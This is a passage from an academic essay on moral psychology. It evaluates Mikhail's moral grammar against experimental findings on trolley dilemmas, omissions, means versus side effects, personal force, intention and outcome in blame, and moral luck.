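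A defender could reasonably add that people make mistakes in building the tree and that several batteries are harder to overlook than one, though this isn't one of the rules. Suppose a reader has the same chance of noticing each battery that serves as a means, and rejects the act if she notices any of them. Ned's 48% would then imply about 23% for Victor and 11% for Ian. The actual figures are 37% and 10%, so the calculation is nearly right for Ian but much too low for Victor.

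Counting batteries also gives very unequal contacts the same weight. The only battery that Ian commits and Victor doesn't is laying hands on the man. That is trivial next to the man being hit by a train, yet acceptance is 27 points lower for Ian than for Victor. Something about pushing a person probably matters more to people than one extra battery would suggest. Later experiments on contact and force address this.

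The count does not explain the differences between the top three rows. Hank, Walter and Oscar all harm a man only as a side effect, but Oscar's acceptance rate is 28 points below Hank's. Timing may be the reason, since the five are safe before Hank's train hits anybody, whereas Oscar's and Walter's victims come to harm before anything stops the train. However, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that the order of good and bad effects influenced whether people classed an act as a killing, while the agent's intention influenced whether they thought it wrong. If that holds for these stories, timing is a poor explanation of the gap. Some readers may instead have thought that Oscar's man helps to slow the train, in which case they would have put him on the main line.

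The same finding raises a more general problem for Mikhail's model, which first classifies the act, as a battery or a homicide, and then derives the verdict from that classification. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people don't base moral judgements on whether they class an act as a killing. Mikhail can reply that the classification that matters in his model is battery, which the study's "killing" question doesn't measure. He would then need evidence that people classify these acts as batteries, at least unconsciously.

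### Whether the trees were drawn to fit the verdicts

Mikhail knew how people judge Bystander and Footbridge when he chose his rules, so a sceptic can suspect that he drew the trees to produce the right answers. His choice to include battery is the most suspicious part. If the model prohibited only homicide, Hank and Ian would each commit one homicide as a side effect, and double effect would excuse them both. The model gets Footbridge right only because it also prohibits battery and puts the batteries on Ian's main line.

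Mikhail can say that he did not invent battery to explain trolley judgements, since it is an old legal concept that courts apply in other kinds of cases. His method also draws its test cases from several branches of law, including contracts and agency, which should limit his freedom to adjust the rules for one puzzle. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it gives weaker support to the claim that ordinary people use it, since lawyers need years of training and still argue about what counts as consent. Demont objects that Mikhail has not shown that the processes he describes generate the deontic structure.

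The trees are easier to test independently. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) used linguistic probes to check whether people represent acts as a given tree predicts. The first study applied the method to two well-known stories from moral psychology, and the results supported the proposed trees. But the study also produced results that the hypothesis had not predicted, and Levine and colleagues used the next three studies to look for explanations. These unexpected results count against some details of the hypothesis, but they also show that the method can produce evidence against it, which a tree drawn to fit the verdicts could not do by itself.

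Even a perfect result on such probes would leave the final step of the conversion untested, because the sentences only show what people think an agent did and why. Someone could reject every moral rule in the model and still agree that Ian threw the man in order to stop the train.

### How finely to describe what an agent intends

Foot's potholers claimed that they did not intend the fat man's death, and philosophers call the difficulty of answering them the problem of closeness. Some effects seem too close to what an agent intends for him to deny intending them, but it is hard to say how close they must be. Ian can make the same claim as the potholers, because he only wanted the man's body to stop the train and would have been delighted if the man had then got up and walked away.

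Under a rule against intended killing, Ian would have a good defence, because his act tree puts the death on a side branch, as a side effect. Mikhail's model removes this defence by forbidding battery as a means. Even if Ian doesn't intend the death, he intends the collision, since that is what stops the train. The same applies to the potholers, who may not need the man dead but do need the explosion to strike his body.

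This does not fully solve the problem. Ian needs a heavy object on the track, but it doesn't have to be a person, let alone an unwilling one. The plan would have worked just as well if the man had volunteered. So Ian could claim that he intended only for the train to hit something heavy, and that the battery was an unfortunate side effect.

The usual legal reply separates the contact from its circumstances. Ian intends the contact and knows that the man has not agreed to it. That is enough for intentional battery, whether or not Ian likes the circumstances. But the model then has to treat Ian's knowledge differently from Hank's. Hank intends to turn the train and knows that it will hit a man, but is excused under the model. Mikhail therefore needs a firm line between the circumstances of an intended event and its further effects, because an agent can disclaim only the effects. A man's unwillingness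 is plausibly a circumstance of his being hit by a train, but it is much less clear whether his being crushed is a circumstance or an effect.

The problem is more serious for philosophers who defend double effect than for Mikhail. They have to show that the line is in the right place and that it matters morally, whereas he only has to find out where people draw it. His tree predicts, for example, that "Ian threw the man in order to make the train hit him" will sound better than "Ian threw the man in order to kill him". If people find the two equally natural, they are putting the death on the tree's main line, and Mikhail has to change the tree.

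### The presumption of good intentions

The intention default might make Mikhail's explanation circular. He explains people's approval of Hank partly by the good intention they attribute to him, but they may attribute that intention because they already approve of what he does.

The default gives Hank and Ian the same end, so it cannot distinguish Bystander from Footbridge. But the model relies on it in every case, and for years Mikhail had no systematic evidence that people make the assumption. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) acknowledged the lack of evidence and tested whether people make it.

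In their first experiment, 169 adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read a version of Bystander and said why the agent threw the switch. In a group told nothing about his purpose, 98% (59 of 60) said he did it to save the five. The share was also 98% in a second group, told he wanted to save the five, but 33% in a third, told he wanted to kill the man.

People may also have given these answers because throwing the switch is itself a sign of good will, since somebody who wanted as many deaths as possible would have left it alone. The second experiment removed that clue by putting one person on the main track and five on the side track. With no information about the agent's purpose, 95% still said that he threw the switch to save the one person, although only 30% thought the act permissible.

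This result answers the charge of circularity well. Most participants condemned the act, and nearly all of them attributed a good intention to the agent, so they cannot have inferred the intention from their approval. The result also fits the third condition of double effect, that the good must outweigh the bad. The fit is imperfect because the model predicts that everyone would reject an act that kills five people to save one.

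Preschool children made a similar but weaker assumption. Levine and colleagues told 133 children aged three to six about a girl who puts up a gate to keep a squirrel away from five children's cookies, so the squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. Of the children who were told nothing about the girl's purpose, 66% said she did not make that child sad on purpose. The share was 60% among those told she had a good purpose and 14% among those told she had a bad one. This assumption could be innate, or children could learn it early from watching people help each other.

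Participants in the adult experiments had to choose between saving and killing as the agent's reason. Their answers show what they took his end to be, but not how people sort the remaining events into means and side effects, which the model needs to distinguish Ned from Oscar. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that people do this sorting with ordinary, nonmoral ways of attributing causes and intentions.

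The first experiment also produced a result the model does not predict. Of the 55 people who had read that the agent wanted to kill the man, 27 called his act permissible. Only 18 of the 55 still said he had meant to save the five, so at least nine people called the act permissible even though they themselves described it as done in order to kill. In the model, double effect cannot excuse such an act, so the prohibitions of battery and homicide still apply. These people may have been judging whether the switch should be thrown, regardless of the motives of the person who throws it.

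Knobe raises a different challenge in *Action trees and moral judgment*, which reports experiments where people's moral judgements appear to change the action tree itself. Mikhail's model already allows some influence like this, since the reader labels effects as good or bad before deciding what the agent intends. But it does not allow a verdict on the whole act to change the tree. If Knobe is right, some of the structure that Mikhail uses to explain a verdict results from that verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, however, think their results undermine the claim that prior moral judgements determine whether people see an effect as intended or as a side effect.

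## Omission, means and contact as tested distinctions

Bystander and Footbridge differ in several ways at once. A cleaner test changes one feature of a story and leaves the rest alone. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three features like this and stated each as a principle:

- Action principle: it is morally worse to cause harm by acting than to cause equal harm by an omission.
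- Intention principle: it is morally worse to harm someone as the means to a goal than to do equal harm as a foreseen side effect.
- Contact principle: it is morally worse to harm someone by physical contact than to do equal harm without contact.

They use "principle" to mean only a single factor that consistently shifts people's judgements. They leave open how people's minds produce the shift.

One of their stories can serve as the baseline for all three distinctions. Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body will slow the boxcar and save five people. This is the same case as Drop Man. Each story below is meant to differ from Evan's in one respect.

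| Principle | Matched story | Difference from Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Jeff does not pull a lever that would stop the man from falling | He lets the man fall |
| Intention | Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there | He does not need the boxcar to hit the man |
| Contact | Frank pushes the man off the footbridge | He touches the man |

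### Eighteen pairs of stories

The analysis covers 332 visitors to the researchers' website, with an average age of 37. Most said they were from the United States, Canada or Britain, and a quarter had studied some moral philosophy. Each rated 30 test stories and two control stories on a scale where 1 meant "forbidden", 4 "permissible" and 7 "obligatory". The test stories formed 18 matched pairs, six for each principle, and some stories belonged to more than one pair.

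The table gives the average difference in rating for each pair, largest first. The number in brackets is the effect size d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Pond 1.69 (0.84) | Burning 1.12 (0.70) | Boxcar 1.07 (0.62) |
| Boat 0.98 (0.49) | Boxcar 0.50 (0.29) | Speedboat 0.89 (0.62) |
| Car 0.90 (0.50) | Shark 0.30 (0.16) | Foreseen burning 0.37 (0.30) |
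| Ship 0.83 (0.41) | Speedboat 0.29 (0.25) | Intended burning 0.24 (0.17) |
| Boxcar 0.70 (0.34) | Switch 0.28 (0.15) | Aquarium 0.17 (0.12) |
| Switch 0.26 (0.13) | Chemical 0.24 (0.15) | Rubble 0.10 (0.07) |
| Average 0.89 (0.45) | Average 0.46 (0.28) | Average 0.47 (0.32) |

All 18 differences are in the predicted direction, and only the Rubble difference is small enough to plausibly be due to chance. But the averages for intention and contact depend on a few pairs. The intention pairs average 0.32 of a point on a seven-point scale without Burning, and the contact pairs average 0.22 without Boxcar and Speedboat. The action effect is more evenly spread, with five of the six pairs at 0.70 or above.

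The researchers then asked participants to explain up to five of their own pairs of ratings, choosing only pairs that had followed the principle. As in the 2007 study, an explanation counted as sufficient if it named a factual difference that could account for the ratings. The percentages below are shares of the 526 coded explanations, and one explanation could fall into several rows.

| Explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
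|---|---|---|---|
| Was sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Named a difference that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to explain them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story or claimed a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most participants could see that one agent touched the victim and the other did not, but many were unwilling to defend contact as a moral distinction. One felt "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man. Cushman and colleagues think people react to contact intuitively, work out afterwards what they reacted to, and then decide that it is morally irrelevant.

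People claimed a mistake, or added facts to the story, after 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged but only 5% of the action pairs. Some of those who claimed a mistake may really have clicked the wrong button, but wrong clicks should be equally common for all three principles, so they would not explain this difference.

Cushman and colleagues conclude that moral judgement involves more than one system, and contrast this with Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism. I don't think the explanations are enough to establish that conclusion.

 

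A single mechanism could use all three features even if some are easier to notice than others when readers compare two texts. A reader can easily spot a push but has to work out whether a plan would work without the victim.

### Why omissions seem less bad

The omission effect extends beyond killing. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) asked 151 psychology students about twelve offences, including theft, littering, flag-burning and cannibalism. Each offence had one version committed by acting and one committed by failing to act. Students rated the omission as significantly less wrong for eleven of the twelve. On a scale from 0 to 100, injuring somebody scored 20 as an action and 12 as an omission, and theft scored 10 and 5. The exception was marijuana use, where the difference was in the same direction but too weak to be conclusive.

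The effect appeared for all twelve offences when students judged the omission first, but for only eight when they judged the action first. Some students who had just condemned an action may have felt bound to condemn the matching omission too. Bartels (2008) found something similar for decisions to do or allow harm. When people evaluated both choices together, the total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing did not. The finding that only 2% denied a moral difference in the action pairs does not contradict this, because Cushman and colleagues asked for explanations only from people who had already drawn the distinction.

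One explanation of the omission effect is that people think omissions do less than actions to cause harm. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, had people compare active and passive harms. Those who thought the active harm was morally worse were also more likely to say that it did more to cause the outcome, and most of them gave this causal difference as their reason.

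However, people's moral judgement could be influencing their causal one. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people held a driver more responsible for causing a crash if he was speeding home to hide cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, avoided this problem by removing the moral content from the stories. In one of their moral stories, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital, and a cord hanging from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. In the nonmoral version, he is late for the theatre, and the cord knocks off a rock. In the matching story about an omission, Jack could slow down to let his cord stop the rock from falling, but he drives on.

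The 20 people who read the nonmoral stories found nothing wrong with either the actions or the omissions, but they still rated the actions as more causal, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated the actions as more intentional, but only by 0.7 points. So people see omissions as weaker causes even when they have nobody to condemn.

Cushman and Young then tested whether this affects moral judgement, using 500 people and stories about selfish agents. In one, a burglar either knocks a barrel into a bystander or fails to stop it from rolling. When the harm was an accident, people still judged the action as more wrong than the omission (2.73 against 2.41). When the agent tried to do harm but none occurred, they did not (4.86 against 5.15). This is expected if the omission effect depends on causing harm, since a failed attempt causes none. In a further experiment with life-and-death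 dilemmas, the gap between actions and omissions was larger for deserved punishment than for wrongness (1.34 points against 0.97). This fits the same explanation, because punishment depends more on who caused the harm. But participants may simply have been following American law, which also punishes harmful omissions less often than harmful actions.

Another explanation is that an omission is weaker evidence of bad intent. Someone who pushes a man into a river probably wanted him in it, but someone who fails to pull him out may have panicked or not understood what was happening. This may account for part of the effect in DeScioli and colleagues' study, because their stories described only observable behaviour and readers had to infer what the agents were thinking. But it cannot easily explain why the effect disappeared for failed attempts, where people were still judging what the agent meant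 to do.

Wrongdoing by omission is often harder to prove to others than wrongdoing by action, and this may also affect how people judge it. Witnesses can see a push, but somebody who did nothing can say he never noticed. If people condemn more readily when others are likely to agree with them, they will be more cautious about condemning omissions. This cannot be a direct reason for excusing Jeff, because every reader of the story knows exactly what he did and why. People would have to be carrying over a habit from situations where proof is scarce.

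If people find passive wrongdoing easier to excuse, they might also prefer it when they are tempted themselves. Gärtner and Sandberg (2017) tested this in three experiments in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* In the first, participants repeatedly chose how to split money with an anonymous partner. For instance, they could take 90 Danish kroner and leave the partner 10, or they could each get 70. One option was already ticked. Some participants had to press a button to confirm it, while others could accept it by letting a 40-second timer run out.

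People were not significantly more likely to take the selfish option when they could do so by waiting. Gärtner and Sandberg think passivity and selfishness often go together in everyday life for other reasons, such as the effort of acting, a suggested default, or not realising that there is a choice. Because their experiments measured behaviour over modest sums rather than moral judgements of harm, they do not refute the omission effect. They are also a poor test of the idea about proof, since the partners were anonymous. The causal explanation has the best direct support of the three, though weaker evidence of intent probably also contributes to the effect in stories that omit the agent's thoughts.

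The matched stories differ in more than whether the agent acts. The man in Jeff's story is already about to fall, whereas the man in Evan's is safe until Evan pulls the lever. May describes another pair, in which James saves five people by poisoning one, and Robert saves five by withholding an antidote from someone who needs it. Robert's victim would have died even if Robert had never existed, whereas James's victim would have lived without James. People may therefore be responding to whether the victim was already under threat, or to whether the victim could have survived without the agent's help.

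These may be part of what people mean by "letting" someone die. If so, calling them confounds is misleading. A researcher could separate them by adding a story where the agent actively kills someone who is about to die anyway. If people excused this as readily as an omission, the existing threat would be what mattered.

May also reports Mikhail's objection that stories about actions often involve a battery, while stories about omissions don't. Mikhail's model includes a ban on battery and a limited duty to rescue, which together might produce an omission effect without a separate action principle. The objection has less force for offences such as littering and flag-burning, which involve no battery in either the action or the omission version.

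### Means and side effects without a push

DeScioli and colleagues also extended the distinction between means and side effects to offences other than killing. In one pair of stories, Tina takes heroin pills to relieve a backache. Tracy wants to take aspirin, but her two aspirins are mixed up with two identical-looking heroin pills, so she swallows all four. Both know they are taking heroin, but only Tina uses it as a means to her goal.

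This effect was less consistent than the omission effect. A group of 95 students judged the side-effect version significantly less wrong for only six of twelve offences, including theft, cheating and pollution. The difference was not significant for heroin, cannibalism and four sexual offences. A further experiment found the effect for eight offences. It appeared for all twelve when participants had to choose between the two versions, which suggests that many people can see a difference but give it little weight.

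*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. When different people rated the means and side-effect cases on a scale, the average effect was d = 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.06). When the same people rated both, it was 0.57 (0.44 to 0.69). For yes-or-no answers, the log odds ratio was 1.59, so the odds of approval were about five times higher for side effects than for means.

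Feltz and May call the overall difference small, although psychologists conventionally count an effect size of 0.8 as large. The average is a poor measure of the effect of means alone, because in most of the studies the means case involved bodily contact and the side-effect case did not, as with Footbridge and Bystander. They report that the effect depends almost entirely on whether there is contact.

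The two stories about a looped track should isolate the distinction better, since nobody touches anybody in either. In Loop (Ned's case), the man on the side track stops the trolley. In the comparison story (Oscar's case), a heavy object behind him does. Feltz and May set out four sets of yes-or-no results:

| Study | Man stops the trolley | Object stops the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
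| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman (2013) | 89% | 89% |
| May (unpublished) | 77% | 77% |

In two of the studies there is no gap, and in three of them a majority approved of using the man. The psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich attribute the gap to the wording of the earlier stories. Readers of Ned's story learned that there was a heavy object on the track and that the object was a man, while Oscar's story presented the man and the object as separate things. Some readers may have disliked the act in Ned's story because the text described a human being as an object.

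Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, also found no significant difference between the two stories, but that result alone is not strong evidence that there is none. With 152 readers of one story and 74 of the other, an ordinary significance test has about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and roughly an 80% chance of detecting one as large as Hauser and colleagues' 16-point gap. Together, the null results make a large effect unlikely, but the studies could easily have missed a small one.

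The looped-track results are a problem for the claim that double effect explains the trolley pattern. In Hauser and colleagues' data, acceptance fell by more than 70 percentage points from Bystander to Footbridge, but by only 16 between the two looped-track stories. If all that mattered were whether the plan uses the victim, the two gaps should be about equal. Using the man may be a necessary part of what people object to in Footbridge, but they must also object to something else.

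### Pushing by hand and pushing with a pole

Greene and colleagues suspected that the important feature of the push was what they called "personal force", not contact. An agent applies personal force when the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing somebody with a hand or a stick counts, but shooting him or dropping him through a trapdoor does not, because the force comes from an explosion in the first case and gravity in the second.

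Members of the public in New York City and Boston each received one version of the footbridge story. In the four versions, Joe could push a workman off with his hands, push him off with a pole, drop him through a trapdoor with a nearby switch, or do the same with a distant switch. Acceptability ratings did not differ significantly between the nearby and distant switches, or between hands and pole. But people rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch (d = 0.40).

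A second set of stories gave the same result. Five swimmers are drowning, and a man can reach them only if he lightens his speedboat by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. On the seven-point scale, pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing him out with an oar scored 2.33. Accelerating so that he fell out scored 3.3, which differed from the oar version by d = 0.69. The contact effect in the 2006 study was therefore probably an effect of personal force, since pushing someone by hand involves both contact and personal force.

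Greene and colleagues also asked participants who read the footbridge story what would be likely to happen in real life. Those who expected a worse result than the story described rated the act as less acceptable. The effect of force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations, which partly answers the worry that participants don't believe a man can stop a trolley. Participants may, however, have made up these expectations after judging, to justify their judgements.

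All these victims were means to the agent's goal. To test whether force also matters when the harm is a side effect, Greene and colleagues compared the two looped-track stories with two new ones. In both new stories, a man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that would save the five, and the man dies when Joe goes to reach it. In one, Joe has to push him out of the way. In the other, Joe runs for the switch and knocks him off as he passes.

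Only the deliberate push got significantly lower ratings than the rest. Running into the man was about as acceptable as turning the trolley in either looped-track story, even though Joe hits him with his own body. The interaction between force and intention was statistically significant (p = 0.006) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variance not explained by the other factors.

The researchers then sorted the 19 stories about actions from the 2006 study in the same way. These are the average ratings, on the scale where 4 means "permissible":

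| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Compared with the top left cell, making the harm a means lowers the rating by 0.67, and adding force raises it by 0.28. If the two effects were independent, a story with both features should score 0.39 lower, but it scores 1.33 lower. Most of the studies in Feltz and May's meta-analysis change both features at once, so they can't be used to detect this interaction. However, the result rests on few stories, with only three in the bottom right cell.

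The results in this table are more favorable to double effect than those of the looped-track experiment. The difference between means and side effects was significant even without personal force (p = 0.02), though less than half as large as when it was present.

Greene and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to moral grammar, which represents acts in legal terms, where muscular force matters little. Mikhail's model fits some of the results better than they suggest. In law, hitting somebody with a pole is battery, just as hitting him with a fist is, so the model predicts that using a pole should make no difference. Pushing a man out of the way is battery on the main line of the act tree, while knocking him off in passing is battery on a branch, and people did judge the push more harshly. The model does not explain why so few people object to Loop, where the collision with the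 man is also on the main line.

It is also unclear whether the man who blocks Joe's way is harmed as a means, because Joe needs to push him but doesn't need him to fall. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this doubt and note that it also applies to the original footbridge story. They leave open whether throwing or pulling someone counts as personal force.

Their results are awkward for philosophers who defend double effect by appealing to ordinary intuitions. If these intuitions are strong mainly when the agent uses his muscles, they seem to support the principle that muscle power makes a killing worse, which hardly anyone would defend.

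### Which effect is strongest

In dilemmas where one person dies and several live, the omission effect is the largest and most reliable of the three. Cushman and Young reused the 2006 stories with new participants, who rated wrongness on a seven-point scale. The average differences were 0.97 for action (0.89 in 2006), 0.44 for contact (0.47 in 2006) and 0.34 for intention (0.46 in 2006). The omission effect also extends to more kinds of offence than the means effect does.

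Contact, or more accurately personal force, comes next. It can have a large effect when the agent uses the victim as a means, but it seems to have little or none when the harm is a side effect. The distinction between means and side effects comes last when nothing else changes, and it is the only one of the three whose effect has repeatedly failed to replicate in a standard pair of cases. People react more strongly when the agent uses personal force on someone as a means than when either feature is present alone.

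This order may not hold outside such dilemmas. In Cushman and Young's stories about burglars and other selfish agents, where the harm was intended and did occur, the omission effect was only 0.17 of a point, smaller than the means effect of 0.31. Perhaps people see little excuse for a burglar who lets a barrel roll into a bystander so that he can escape.

The way researchers present the stories also affects the results. May points out that participants who read many matched pairs may work out which distinction the researchers have in mind and answer accordingly. That could have inflated all three effects in the 2006 study and in Cushman and Young's repetition of it. It cannot explain the effect of personal force in Greene and colleagues' experiments, where each person read only one story. Several of the conflicting looped-track results come from designs of this kind, so the means effect most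 needs large new studies with neutral wording and a single story per reader.

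## Intention and outcome in judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment

The agent in a trolley story knows what will happen, so such stories cannot show how people judge somebody who does harm by mistake, or who tries to do harm and fails. To study these judgements, researchers vary what the agent believes separately from what happens, as in the story of Grace and the white powder.

Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, used 64 stories of this kind. In one, Steve and Nathan are restocking shelves in a storeroom. Nathan is working just below the top shelf when Steve puts a box on it. The story has four versions:

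| | The shelf holds and Nathan is fine | The shelf breaks and hurts Nathan |
|---|---|---|
| Steve thinks it will hold | Neutral act | Accident |
| Steve thinks it will break | Failed attempt | Intended harm |

Comparing the rows shows how much Steve's belief matters for a given outcome, and comparing the columns shows how much the outcome matters for a given belief. Someone who judged only by outcomes would condemn the accident and excuse the failed attempt, while someone who judged only by states of mind would do the reverse.

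No version states that Steve wants to hurt Nathan. Readers infer this desire because he puts a box on a shelf that he expects to break, so the design varies belief and desire together.

### Four questions about the same act

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied desire, belief and outcome separately. In one story, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding metal that her partner is holding. The eight versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether it does. Each visitor to the study's website rated eight stories, each with a different setting and combination of these factors, and 160 people answered each question. The table gives the share of the variation between versions of a story that each factor explained. Interactions and error accounted for the rest.

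| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People based their judgements of wrongness and permissibility almost entirely on Jenny's state of mind. Her state of mind was also the main influence on their judgements of blame and punishment, but the outcome's share of the influence was about seven times as large for these as for wrongness and permissibility.

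These percentages would probably change with different stories. They depend on how bad the harms are, and a burnt hand or a punched nose is mild compared with the deaths in trolley cases. They also describe average ratings, so they don't show disagreement between participants.

Belief affected answers to all four questions more than desire did. Cushman finds this intuitive. Someone who serves a cake she believes is poisonous does wrong even if she wishes her guest no harm, but someone who hopes it is poisonous without believing it at all does not. He admits that some participants may have inferred what Jenny wanted from what she believed, or the reverse.

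The results mostly fit Mikhail's model, which is about permissibility and also gives belief a leading role, because practical certainty of a harmful contact counts as intent. Failed attempts are harder for the model to explain. Battery requires contact, and none occurs if Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time, yet people judge Jenny almost as harshly as if her partner had been burned. Mikhail could add a rule against attempts, as the law does, or draw act trees of what the agent expects to happen. The second change would not affect his analysis of the trolley cases, where the agent's expectations are always correct.

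### Two processes or one

Cushman's participants readily blamed agents who tried and failed to cause harm, contrary to what attribution theory, an older tradition in psychology, would predict. Attribution theory held that people first ask whether an agent caused harm and only then consider her state of mind, so an agent who causes no harm should get no blame. In Cushman's results, the effects of mental state and outcome were roughly additive.

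Cushman proposed that moral judgement involves two processes. In one, people start from a harmful outcome and work out who caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility come from the second process, while both contribute to blame and punishment. Any theory has to allow that people analyse causes and intentions separately, but Cushman also claims, more controversially, that each analysis produces its own moral judgement and that the two judgements compete.

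This leads to the odd prediction that people will punish a failed attempt to harm somebody less if the victim suffers the same harm from an unrelated cause. The harm triggers the first process, which traces it to something other than the agent and so counts against punishing her. If no harm occurs, the first process has nothing to explain, and punishment depends only on the second.

Cushman tested this by changing the stories in which the agent causes no harm. In the new version of Jenny's story, her partner lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burnt. Ratings of blame and punishment were much lower than in the original experiments. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness.

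In a further experiment, a runner called Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on the salad of his rival, Smith, wrongly believing that they will kill him. In one version Smith is unharmed. In the other he dies from an allergy to hazelnuts already in the salad. Participants were more likely to say Brown deserved no prison time when Smith died, an effect Cushman calls "blame blocking". In a sample of 400, 34.5% of those who read that version said so, against 19.5% of those who read the other. In a second sample of 200, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among participants who did give Brown a sentence, its length did not differ significantly between the versions.

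He also warns that it needs testing with new stories, since this experiment used only one pair. As printed in his paper, the hazelnut version mistakenly gives Brown the allergy, which would have confused anyone who read it in that form. A simpler explanation is that a second cause distracts people from the agent. Cushman rejects this because distraction should also affect judgements of wrongness, which he says did not change. But the wrongness ratings were slightly but significantly lower in the new version, so distraction may explain some of the effect.

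Research on divided attention independently supports the two-process account. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which people judged stories while doing another demanding task. Participants condemned accidents more harshly than usual, even though they could still tell that the harm was accidental. Their judgements of failed attempts did not change. We would expect these results if excusing an accident means overriding an initial condemnation based on the harm.

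### Beliefs and the brain

The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, is active when people think about what others believe. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind*, measured its activity while people judged stories with the two-by-two design. The region was active for all four versions and most active for failed attempts, where the agent's belief is the only reason to condemn her. According to Cushman, the same study found signs of mental conflict only for accidents, as his account predicts.

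Brain scans can't show that people need the right temporoparietal junction to use beliefs. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, therefore used magnetic pulses to disrupt it briefly, before or during judgement. This led people to rate failed attempts as less forbidden than they did when a control site was stimulated.

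According to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, eight people took part in the first experiment and twelve in the second. Experiments this small can reliably detect only large effects, and their statistically significant results tend to overestimate the true effect. The psychologist Liane Young told Live Science that stimulation also made judgements of accidents harsher, but Leloup and colleagues report that this effect was not significant.

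Later experiments used weak electrical currents, with inconsistent results. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) also made people more lenient towards failed attempts. But Leloup and colleagues point out that the same current made people more lenient towards neutral acts, where there was no harmful belief to overlook. Another team found an effect on accidents but none on attempts.

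Leloup and colleagues asked about blame in one experiment and punishment in another. A weak current meant to make the region less excitable made judgements of accidents slightly harsher, though the effect was only marginally significant. A stronger current of the same type made them more lenient. Neither current affected judgements of failed attempts. Asking about blame and punishment instead of permissibility may partly explain these results, since Cushman found that they depend on different information. But it doesn't explain why the two currents had opposite effects.

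Soutschek and Mattes (2025), in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, combined 94 papers with 4,073 participants. Stimulating the temporo-parietal junction on either side of the brain changed performance on social tasks by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The average was similar (0.36) for norm-guided behaviour, which includes moral judgements. Effects varied considerably between studies and were generally stronger with magnetic than with electrical stimulation.

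It is therefore reasonable to believe that the region helps people use beliefs in moral judgement, though the 2010 experiments alone would be weak evidence. Its exact contribution is uncertain. Leloup and colleagues suggest that it may process false beliefs, desires that differ from the reader's own, or circumstances that excuse the agent. The region also handles beliefs in tasks unrelated to morality, which is consistent with Hauser, Young and Cushman's view that general systems supply the moral faculty with information. This finding does not help to decide whether that faculty applies rules.

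### Moral luck

Cushman describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar, drive home drunk and lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal can expect a $250 fine, while Peter faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison for vehicular manslaughter. They seem to have behaved equally badly, but Peter was unlucky. Philosophers call this kind of case moral luck.

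People also judge agents who mean no harm more harshly when they cause it, though the difference is smaller. Young (2011) reports that people judge Grace more harshly when she accidentally poisons her co-worker than when she gives her co-worker real sugar, though her intention is the same in both cases.

The difference may not be due to luck alone. Someone who learns that Peter hit a child may infer that he was driving fast, or in a place where children play, and so blame him for greater carelessness rather than for his bad luck. This inference is sensible in real life, where accidents are some evidence of how people drive. It is a mistake if the two men drove identically, since a single crash cannot show that the same driving was riskier in Peter's case.

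Readers can still make this inference when a story states the agent's beliefs. They know that Grace thinks the powder is sugar, but not whether she should have checked, and they have no reason to consider that question when the coffee is harmless.

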